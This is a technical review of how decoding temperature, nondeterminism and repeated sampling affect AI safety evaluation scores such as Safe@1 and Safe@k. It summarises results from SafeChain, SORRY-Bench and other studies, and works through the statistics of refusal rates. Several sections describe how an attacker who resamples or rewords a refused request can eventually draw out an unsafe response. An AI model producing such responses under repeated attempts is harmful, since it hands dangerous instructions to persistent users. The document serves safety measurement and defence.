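Identical text is much harder to get than identical labels. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six different versions of a program in 50 runs at temperature zero, and all six got the same result on the paper's measure. Refusal labels can also stay the same when the wording changes slightly. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 2,859 pairs of greedy responses generated with and without speculative decoding, a method for speeding up the model. The text differed in 267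 pairs, but the safety label differed in only 10.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, treats temperature zero as deterministic when reporting results, because the remaining variation affects only the few items on which the model gives two options almost equal probability. This is reasonable for short answers, but a chain of thought with thousands of tokens will usually contain at least one near-tie, as the MATH-500 responses show.

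A sampled evaluation can meet the third standard without meeting either of the others. Repeated greedy runs can also produce a distribution of answers, but it reflects server traffic and hardware as well as the model. In the Feynman test, "Queens" and "New York City" must have had nearly equal probabilities for rounding to switch them, so sampling at T = 1 would presumably have produced each about equally often. Greedy decoding produced "Queens" 992 times and "New York City" eight times. The frequency of an answer in repeated greedy runs therefore doesn't measure the probability that the model gives it.

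### Hosted models in 2026

Many current models don't allow greedy decoding. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two services. The GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models rejected a temperature of zero, and the Gemini models accepted the setting but ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites DeepSeek documentation stating that temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. Two identical requests to that model with temperature set to zero returned the same correct answer with different derivations.

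Suzuki used 70 prompts to ask each service whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a given requirement. Each answer had to include a label (such as "Satisfied"), a reason, and supporting quotations. The table shows how many prompts received different labels, or answers with different wording, across five runs on the same day.

| Model and service | Temperature zero | Label changed | Text changed |
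|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | Accepted | 4 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Accepted | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | Rejected | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | Rejected | 11 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | Accepted | 0 | 0 |

Only the Haiku and Gemma rows test temperature zero. Haiku's text was clearly less stable through Anthropic's Claude API than through Amazon's service, although the difference in labels could be due to chance. Through the Claude API, two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 3.4% of the time on average. At that rate, a company that runs 500 test prompts before and after an update would see about 17 labels change even if the update did nothing. The true rate could be from about 1% to 7%. The prompts were at least 12,000 characters long, and the rate may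 be lower for shorter ones.

Suzuki's employer sells the deterministic system that produced the Gemma row, but he also tested the cause directly by turning the batch-size fix on and off. With the fix on and eight programs sending prompts at once, all 350 responses matched those from a server handling one request at a time. With it off, the text changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label changed on five. The fix made the run take 18% longer, a smaller slowdown than in the 2025 post.

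### Variation from the judge

Even identical responses can receive different scores if the judge is a language model. Suppose a model gives the same 100 answers every time, but ten of them are each equally likely to pass or fail when judged. The judge alone then gives the score a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25) ≈ 1.6 points.

Lowering a judge model's temperature reduces the variation in its verdicts but does not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the flip rate of repeated verdicts fell from 13.3% at T = 1 to 2.8% at T = 0 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored the same 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The judge's average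 scores tracked the true ordering of the responses equally well at all three temperatures, so averaging several verdicts can make up for much of the noise.

Run-to-run variation may have little effect on a ranking if the judge runs at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between a fifth and three-quarters of neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmark had too few prompts. Noise from running the judge only once made at most one more pair indistinguishable. Replacing Gemini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge had a larger effect, reversing the order of about 18% of the model pairs on Arena-Hard.

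### Repeating someone else's greedy run

Repeating a greedy run reliably produces identical text only if the model's weights, prompt, number format, software, settings and GPU type stay the same, and the results don't depend on the batch. Suzuki's server met these conditions and produced the same output for every prompt in ten runs over two days. When he moved his system to a different GPU model, 30 of 650 labels changed on identical prompts. Two machines with the new GPU model produced identical results.

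With a hosted model, the user controls little beyond the prompt and the settings that the provider accepts. Matching results from a few runs don't prove that a model's output is stable. If the output has a 45% chance of changing on each run, five runs will still all match about 5% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash's label for each prompt stayed the same across all five runs on each day, but one or two labels, depending on the service, were different on the second day.

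A different greedy score therefore does not prove that the original was wrong or that the model has changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, two greedy runs on different hardware set-ups would typically differ by about 13 points, or four problems. A difference of that size on a 500-question benchmark like MATH-500 would need another explanation.

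## What Safe@1 and Safe@k measure

If a model gives a different answer once in 100 runs, its capability score barely changes. On a safety benchmark, that one response could contain instructions for making a weapon, and someone who keeps asking may eventually get it. Safety evaluators therefore need to know how often a model's responses are unsafe and whether repeated requests ever produce an unsafe one. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, introduced a separate score for each.

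### Three scores from the same responses

The evaluator samples K responses to a prompt, and a judge labels each one safe (s = 1) or unsafe (s = 0). For that prompt,

Safe@1 = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

ConsSafe@K = 1 if at least K/2 of the responses are safe, otherwise 0

Safe@K = 1 if all K responses are safe, otherwise 0

The benchmark score is the average over prompts. *SafeChain* uses K = 5. The table shows what one prompt contributes to each score and includes pass@5 for comparison, counting a safe response as a success.

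| Safe responses out of five | Safe@1 | ConsSafe@5 | Safe@5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safe@k counts a prompt as safe only if all k responses are safe, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Extra attempts can therefore only lower Safe@k, while they can only raise pass@k. Both rules fit the way people use the responses. A programmer can test five programs and keep the one that works, but a response that gives dangerous instructions is still harmful when the other four are refusals.

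ConsSafe@5 is a majority vote over five responses. It measures the model's usual behaviour on a prompt, but it scores a prompt as fully safe even if two of the five responses were unsafe.

*SafeChain* also uses the name Safe@1 for a greedy run with one response per prompt, so the term is as ambiguous as pass@1. Other papers have since used the name, including *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which reports Safe@1 on one of the same prompt sets.

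### Estimating Safe@k

Safe@k is pass^k with "safe" in place of "correct". If p is now the probability that a sampled response is safe, the true Safe@k is the average of pᵏ over prompts. The pass^k estimator that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed for customer-service agents works here too. If c of n responses to a prompt are safe,

Safe@k = the average over prompts of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

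If each response is independently safe with probability p, a set of k responses is entirely safe with probability pᵏ. The expected share of entirely safe sets among all possible sets of k from the n sampled responses is therefore also pᵏ. With 9 safe responses out of 10 and k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible sets are entirely safe, so the estimate is 0.5. When n equals k, as in *SafeChain*, there is only one set, so the estimate for each prompt is either 0 or 1.

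The shortcut (c/n)ᵏ gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59, in this example. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this estimate of Safe@k is too high on average, which makes a model look safer than it is. For the same reason, the matching shortcut for pass@k is too low on average and makes a model look less capable than it is.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business workflows, uses the shortcut for pass^k anyway, because the counting formula gives zero whenever c is smaller than k. With 19 successes in 20 runs and k = 20, the counting formula gives 0 and the shortcut gives 0.36. Under the counting formula, such an agent scores 1 whenever all 20 runs succeed, which makes up for the zeros on average.

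The counting formula can't be used when k is larger than n. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead estimates how p varies across a benchmark's questions and calculates pass^k from that distribution. With 10 samples per question, its estimates of pass^60 differed from an 80-sample reference by 4.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. The tests used mathematics and science questions, and rare safety failures would probably be harder to estimate. A prompt with p = 0.99 has only a 55% chance of giving 60 safe responses out of 60, but it is hard to distinguish with 10 samples from a prompt that is always safe.

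### Relation to attack success rates

If "unsafe" means that the attack worked, Safe@1 and Safe@k convert directly into attack success rates:

- With one sampled response per request, the attack success rate is 1 − Safe@1.
- With the worst of k responses per request, it is 1 − Safe@k, which is pass@k from the attacker's point of view.

A response can contain harmful material without fulfilling the request, so the labels don't always match. The meaning of a formula also depends on whether it counts the attacker's successes or the agent's. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, defines its attack success rate by successful attacks and then applies pass^k to trials that "succeed". Here pass^k is meant to measure the agent's reliability, so a success has to mean that the agent resisted. If c counted successful attacks, the formula would give the chance that an attack works in all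 k trials, which is much lower than the chance that it works at least once.

*CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic code, also argues that security reverses the logic of pass@k, because an attacker needs only one flaw. But its main score is the share of generated programs with at least one vulnerability, which corresponds to 1 − Safe@1. This score suits a developer who will use one program, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is on a particular task. A rate of 70% could mean that every prompt produces vulnerable code 70% of the time, or that 70% of prompts always do.

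### The SafeChain results

Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models on the 310 requests in StrongReject, all of which violate usage policies. They also used 250 randomly chosen prompts from WildJailbreak, in which language models disguise harmful requests with tactics learned from real conversations. Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding. For the sampled scores, each model gave five responses per prompt at its default settings, but only on 60 of the StrongReject prompts and 50 of the WildJailbreak prompts.

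The table gives the scores in percent, with the number of prompts in brackets. R1-1.5B to R1-70B are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | StrongReject, greedy (310) | Safe@1, sampled (60) | Safe@5 (60) | WildJailbreak, greedy (250) | Safe@1, sampled (50) | Safe@5 (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 36.0 |
| R1-7B | 36.4 | 35.3 | 15.0 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 28.0 |
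| R1-8B | 46.6 | 47.7 | 18.3 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| R1-14B | 42.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| R1-32B | 50.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 38.0 |
| R1-70B | 55.3 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 71.6 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 93.7 | 78.3 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 56.0 |
| Skywork-o1 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| QwQ | 97.1 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 46.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 36.0 |
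| Gemini-Thinking | 89.5 | 88.0 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 44.0 |
| Kimi-k1.5 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 41.7 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 24.0 |

Safe@5 is lower than sampled Safe@1 for every model, by 4 to 31 points on StrongReject and 11 to 23 on WildJailbreak. On StrongReject, DeepSeek-R1 has a sampled Safe@1 of 93.7% and a Safe@5 of 78.3%, because 19 of its 300 responses were unsafe and these came from 13 of the 60 prompts. Only one prompt produced mostly unsafe responses, so R1's ConsSafe@5 is 98.3%. A user who sent each prompt once would rarely get an unsafe response, but sending each one five times would produce at least one unsafe response for more than a fifth of the prompts.

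The choice of score can also change a ranking. On StrongReject, Sky-T1 is 5 points behind R1-14B by Safe@1 but almost 7 points ahead by Safe@5. That lead is only four prompts, so it could be due to chance. The table compares each model at its developer's default temperature, which ranges from 0.6 for the smaller R1 models to 1 for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-k1.5.

Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses. It agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 test responses, after the researchers dropped the cases they were unsure about. False alarms affect Safe@5 more than Safe@1, because wrongly flagging one of five safe responses changes the prompt's Safe@5 score from one to zero. If Llama-Guard wrongly flagged 11.8% of all safe responses, a perfectly safe model would have a Safe@5 of about 53%. The real false alarm rate for clear refusals must be much lower, since QwQ reached 93.3%,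 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the published version of *SafeChain* adds, scored 100% on StrongReject.

The input to Llama-Guard included the chain of thought as well as the final answer. When the researchers had it label the two parts separately for the R1 models, 22.4% of the StrongReject responses had an unsafe chain of thought and a safe answer. If a product hides the chain of thought, the table probably understates how safe these models are for its users.

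The greedy and sampled Safe@1 columns don't isolate the effect of decoding, because they use different sets of prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.7% on StrongReject with greedy decoding and 93.7% with sampling, but the greedy score comes from all 310 prompts and the sampled score from 60, which may be easier. Even if those 60 were selected at random, R1's greedy score on them would typically differ from its full score by about four points. Easier prompts can't be the whole explanation, because five of the 12 models scored lower on the small set. The small sets are parts of the full sets, so averaging the existing greedy labels over the same 60 and 50 prompts would have allowed a fair comparison without new runs.

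### SafeChain's temperature sweep and other interventions

In a separate test, Jiang, Xu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.2 for R1-7B and R1-8B and found that safety declined as the temperature rose. R1-7B's Safe@5 fell from 30% to below 20%. They didn't test temperature zero, so the results don't show whether greedy decoding is safer than sampling.

Safe@5 can fall even when the average response is no less safe. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always responds safely to one prompt and never to another. Safe@1 and Safe@5 are both 50%. If a higher temperature changes the probabilities of a safe response to 0.8 and 0.2, Safe@1 is still 50%, but Safe@5 falls to 16%. The model now sometimes responds unsafely to the first prompt, which lowers Safe@5, and its occasional safe responses to the second barely raise it.

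The paper also reports that changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect on safety. This is surprising because the lowest top-k setting, 1, is greedy decoding, which should make Safe@5 equal to Safe@1. At default settings, R1-7B's two scores on StrongReject differ by 20 points, so at least one of them should change noticeably as top-k rises from 1.

Removing the chain of thought had a much larger effect than changing the temperature. A method called ZeroThink forced the models to skip it by starting each response with an empty chain of thought. On StrongReject, this raised R1-7B's Safe@5 from 15.0% to 96.7% and R1-8B's from 18.3% to 98.3%. Part of the gain must come from Llama-Guard having no chain of thought to mark as unsafe, but this can hardly explain 80 points. Forcing a much longer chain of thought left R1-7B's score at 15.0% but raised R1-70B's from 33.3% to 68.3%.

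The researchers used the Safe@5 criterion to filter the paper's training data. They had R1-70B answer each of 50,000 instructions five times and kept an instruction only if all five responses were safe. Training on one response to each of the 40,000 selected instructions raised R1-7B's greedy StrongReject score from 36.4% to 53.4% and R1-8B's from 46.6% to 62.3%. They tested the trained models only with greedy decoding, so the paper doesn't show whether Safe@5 also improved.

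### Why Safe@k does not follow from Safe@1

R1-8B's sampled Safe@1 on StrongReject is 47.7%. If every prompt had this probability of a safe response, Safe@5 would be 0.477⁵, or 2.5%, which is one or two of the 60 prompts. The measured value is 18.3%, or 11 prompts. It is higher because prompts differ in risk, and R1-8B almost always responds safely to some of them.

For two responses, the difference is exactly the variance of p across prompts. If m is the mean of p, then

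Safe@2 = mean of p² = m² + Var(p)

A variance can't be negative, so Safe@2 is at least m². For any larger k, the proof starts from the factorisation

pᵏ − mᵏ − k mᵏ⁻¹(p − m) = (p − m) × [pᵏ⁻¹ + pᵏ⁻²m + … + mᵏ⁻¹ − k mᵏ⁻¹]

The bracket contains k terms minus k copies of mᵏ⁻¹. If p is larger than m, every term is at least mᵏ⁻¹, so both factors on the right are positive or zero. If p is smaller than m, neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, which means that for every prompt

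pᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k mᵏ⁻¹(p − m)

Averaging over prompts removes the last term, because the mean of p − m is zero. This leaves

mean of pᵏ ≥ (mean of p)ᵏ

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same p. Safe@k also can't exceed Safe@1, because pᵏ is never larger than p. For R1-8B, a Safe@1 of 47.7% therefore means only that the true Safe@5 is between 2.5% and 47.7%.

Three imaginary models, each with a Safe@1 of 90%, show how much this range can hide.

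| Probability of a safe response | Safe@5 | Safe@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every prompt | 59% | 0.003% |
| 1 on half the prompts, 0.8 on the rest | 66% | 50% |
| 1 on 90% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 90% | 90% |

A persistent attacker can get an unsafe response to almost any request from the model in the top row. The model in the bottom row never responds unsafely to 90% of requests, but it fails on the other 10% at the first attempt. Fixing it requires finding those requests, while the model in the top row needs better safety on every request.

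*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, gives a real example closer to the bottom row. It ran each combination of task, model and agent software four times under attack. The chance of at least one compromise was 46.0% with one run, 51.0% with two, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four. If every combination had the same 46% risk on each run, the figure for four runs would be 91.5%. The four rates imply that about 45% of combinations resisted every time, 37% failed every time and 18% had mixed results.

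### What clean samples leave open

A prompt that produces five safe responses gets full marks on Safe@5, but its failure rate may still be well above zero. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n safe responses in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the 95% upper limit by finding the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

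(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent responses, all safe | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If all n responses to a prompt are safe and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this as the "rule of three" for drug trials. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no harm occurred in a small trial, and the same caution applies to a model. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 safe responses to the same prompt.

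The limit of 95% for a single response assumes that the response was sampled. A greedy response isn't a random draw, so a safe greedy response sets no limit on the failure rate under sampling.

The limit also depends on what the failure rate refers to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 300 safe responses to 60 StrongReject prompts, five for each. If the responses are independent and the labels correct, this result supports three different limits:

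- Its average failure rate on these 60 prompts is at most 1.0%.
- Its failure rate on any one of them could be as high as 45%, because only five responses bear on it.
- Its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind could be up to 4.9%, because the test covered only 60 prompts, however many responses each received. This also assumes that the 60 prompts are a random sample.

Anthropic's service may also filter requests or responses, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues point out, so the result describes the model together with any filters.

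### How risk builds up over repeated attempts

If each response fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Failure rate | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

Even if a model gives 100 safe responses in a test, its failure rate could still be 3%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of giving at least one unsafe response in the next 100 attempts.

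Users of a deployed model send many different requests, each with its own failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the combined risk of one response to each of n requests as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The risk of at least one failure across many requests can be high even when no single request is likely to fail. For example, 10,000 requests with a failure rate of 0.03% each have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

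The few requests with the highest failure rates often account for much of the danger, and a small test may miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the highest failure rates among 100 to 1,000 requests and used them to predict the highest among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured how likely a model was to write a specific harmful sentence, because sampling enough full responses would have taken a lot of compute.

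Both formulas assume that results are independent once the failure rates are known. Repeating a greedy request breaks this assumption because every attempt should return the same text. Sampled responses can also be dependent, for example if a service returns a stored response or an agent's run uses files that an earlier run changed. When failures tend to occur together, the chance of at least one failure grows more slowly with extra attempts than the formula predicts.

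*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, suggests checking for such links by comparing measured pass@k and pass^k with the values that independent trials would give. On a whole benchmark, differences between prompts can produce a gap between the two even if the responses to each prompt are fully independent. Such differences could explain why R1-8B's measured Safe@5 is 16 points above 0.477⁵. A test for linked responses therefore has to compare repeated runs of the same prompt.

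A Safe@k score from k identical prompts may overstate how well a model resists attackers who learn from its earlier responses. These attackers can reword a refused request or build on a partial answer, so the failure rate may rise from one attempt to the next.

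## How much safety scores change with temperature and repeated sampling

In several tests, the average share of unsafe responses changed little between greedy decoding and T = 1. But the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe response across many attempts can rise steeply over the same range.

### Average scores up to T = 1

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models on *SORRY-Bench*, their set of 440 unsafe requests, with ten on each of 44 topics. Most models answered each request once at T = 0.7. A small judge model that they trained on human labels marked each response as fulfilling or refusing the request. They repeated the test on six models with greedy decoding and report that the results closely matched the main ones. They also ran 26 open-weight models three times each and describe the effect of random sampling as generally negligible.

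This stability comes partly from averaging over many requests. If a model fulfils 30% of requests on average, the standard deviation of its score between sampled runs on the same 440 requests is at most 2.2 points. It is smaller if the model always refuses some requests and always fulfils others. Two points hardly matter on a benchmark where models' fulfilment rates ranged from below 10% to above 90%, but a steady average shows little about how consistently a model responds to any single request.

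In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of temperatures on one open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT. They used six temperatures, with top-p at 0.9 and one response per prompt. The prompts were 436 of the SORRY-Bench requests and 1,200 from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the responses. SORRY-Bench's own judge also labelled the SORRY-Bench responses, and Meta's Llama Guard 2 labelled the AILuminate ones. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge marked as unsafe.

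| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Claude Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

Up to T = 1, no column varies by more than 3.4 points or shows a steady trend. Replacing top-p with top-k or min-p at T = 1 also made little difference, giving 4.1% and 3.0% on SORRY-Bench with Claude Haiku as the judge. A second greedy run of the same model produced 13 unsafe responses (3.0%) instead of 17 (3.9%). This difference is as large as the whole range from greedy decoding to T = 1 in that column, so the test could not have detected a small effect of temperature.

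Other choices had larger effects. SORRY-Bench's own judge labeled almost four times as many greedy responses unsafe as Claude Haiku did. In a separate test on four sizes of Qwen3, switching on the long chain of thought without changing the weights raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

In SafeChain's tests, two small reasoning models became less safe as the temperature rose from 0.4 to 1.2. Results from one ordinary chat model therefore aren't enough to conclude that temperature is harmless for every model.

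### Why garbled text can pass for safety

Above T = 1, even the direction of the change depends on the judge. Between T = 1 and T = 1.3, the unsafe share on SORRY-Bench more than doubled according to Claude Haiku but fell by almost two thirds according to the benchmark's own judge, which rated no responses unsafe at T = 1.6. On AILuminate, raising T from 1.3 to 1.6 lowered the unsafe share according to Claude Haiku but increased it according to Llama Guard 2.

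Latif and colleagues attribute the score of zero to degenerate text. SORRY-Bench counts a response as fulfilment only if it contains content that helps with the unsafe request, so nonsense counts as refusal. A capability benchmark marks the same nonsense as wrong, so garbled text lowers a model's capability score and improves its safety score. This effect can be large. When Xie and colleagues encoded their requests, most models couldn't decode them and often wrote nonsense, and measured fulfilment fell by 15 to 68 points.

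If a share g of the responses is garbled and the judge labels all of these safe, then

measured unsafe share = (1 − g) × unsafe share among coherent responses

If OLMo's coherent responses were as unsafe at T = 1.3 as at T = 1, the fall in its unsafe rate from 15.6% to 5.7% would mean that about 63% of its responses at T = 1.3 were garbled. Nobody measured that share, but it is plausible. La Rosa sampled Llama-3.1-8B at the same temperature without filtering out unlikely tokens, and about half of its answers to his school-level mathematics problems ran to the length limit.

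The rise under Claude Haiku is harder to interpret. Random tokens could have disrupted refusals that the model would otherwise have completed, which would be a real loss of safety. Claude Haiku could also have misclassified garbled text about a dangerous subject as help with it. The paper has no human labels for these responses, so the 8.3% is weak evidence that the model became more harmful. Reading the 36 SORRY-Bench responses behind that figure would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

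Unfinished and missing responses cause a similar problem. In a greedy test on AILuminate, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer for only 765 of the 1,200 prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. That is 18.3% of the answers but 11.7% of the prompts. The lower figure counts the 435 missing answers as safe, although the model had not refused those requests. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 211 prompts ended in an empty response or a block by the provider, and the main score counted them as safe. Leaving them out raises its unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0%. Whether to count them matters less to someone testing the whole service, because a blocked request gives the user nothing.

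### Labels that change while the average stays low

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) looked at individual prompts, giving 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its five responses at one temperature don't all get the same label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that flipped.

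| Setting | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| T = 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

All four models flip more often at T = 1 than with greedy decoding, although most of Qwen3-8B's increase comes before T = 0.3. The rates also depend on the number of seeds. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies otherwise, a set of five responses will include both a refusal and a compliant response 41% of the time, and a set of twenty will include both 88% of the time. Flip rates therefore can't be compared between studies that used different numbers of seeds.

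Many of the flips are between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 responses per prompt, pooled over the four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts had more than one label. The share that switched between safe and unsafe was 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and 11.4% if it counts as safe.

Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of responses, while the paper's label totals imply an average of about 7% at the other three temperatures. Larsen suggests that some responses at T = 1 were too incoherent to help with the request. This explanation is reasonable because the study used no top-p or top-k filter, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points of accuracy under similar conditions in La Rosa's MMLU-Pro test. But Larsen did not measure coherence, and incoherent text may explain some of the extra flips as well as the lower compliance.

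Larsen also recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because the labels are more stable there. The paper's main measure, the Safety Stability Index, is the share of responses to a prompt that have the most common label, so even a model that complies with a dangerous request 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect score of 1. In the paper's data, the least stable temperature has the lowest rate of full compliance. The recommendation therefore needs evidence that the stable labels at low temperature are mostly refusals on the prompts that matter.

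Stability also varies with the subject of the request. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 80% of responses had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. The model complied fully in 45.9% of its responses to copyright requests, enough to account for nearly all of its full compliance on the 876 prompts. Larsen assigned the topics by keyword, and the counts are slightly inconsistent, since three topics alone would contain more unstable prompts than the paper reports for the whole set. Even so, much of this model's instability seems to involve requests to reproduce protected text, and complying with those is less serious than giving instructions for violence.

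### What repeated greedy runs show

Between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped even with greedy decoding, where the seed should have no effect. Llama-3.1-8B wrote exactly the same text in all five greedy runs on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences in text mainly to rounding when the server processes requests in batches.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, caused some of the flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so its verdicts could vary even when the text was identical. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the same text all five times for 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so on only one of 643 such prompts.

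The judge alone caused those nine of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 greedy flips, and it may have caused more, because the check leaves out every prompt where the wording varied. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the remaining prompts, it would have produced mixed labels on about 51 prompts even if the model's responses had never changed. The true number could be higher or lower, since responses that vary in wording may be harder or easier to judge.

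The rate of full compliance also depended on the judge. Llama 3.1 70B relabelled the responses of two of the models and classed 5.6% of them as full compliance, compared with 8.3% for Claude. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels. Among the responses they agreed on, 17.5% of prompts still had more than one label across the 20 settings, down from 26.8%, so disagreement between judges can't explain all the instability.

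Larsen used the Llama judge's labels to estimate how many responses an evaluator needs. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen took the most common of the five labels at each temperature as the reference and calculated how often a smaller sample would match it.

| Setting | One response | Three responses | Five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 98.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| T = 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| T = 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
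| T = 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 100% |

The last column is always 100% because it compares the five labels with themselves. The other columns are also somewhat too high, because each smaller sample is part of the set of five it is compared with. For example, if a model refuses a request 60% of the time, its true majority label is refusal, and a single response matches that label 60% of the time. But a single response matches the majority label of a set of five that includes it 70% of the time.

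Larsen concludes from the first row that one response is enough with greedy decoding. The 98.7% measures agreement between one greedy label and other greedy labels from the same model. It shows that repeating the greedy run adds little, which is useful to a company whose product decodes greedily, but it doesn't measure how the same model behaves at T = 1. The model could refuse a request in every greedy run and still have a 30% chance of complying when it samples, and the table would look the same. Larsen collected responses to each prompt at both settings, but the paper doesn't report a direct comparison.

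Across all four temperatures combined, a single response matches the most common label among 20 responses 92.5% of the time, a sample of three matches it 95.1% of the time, and a sample of ten matches it 97.8% of the time. These figures come from one model and measure how well a small sample finds the most common label. If a model refuses a harmful request in 18 of 20 responses and complies in 2, the most common label is refusal, and a sample of three refusals counts as correct. Agreement can therefore be high even when the model has a 10% chance of complying.

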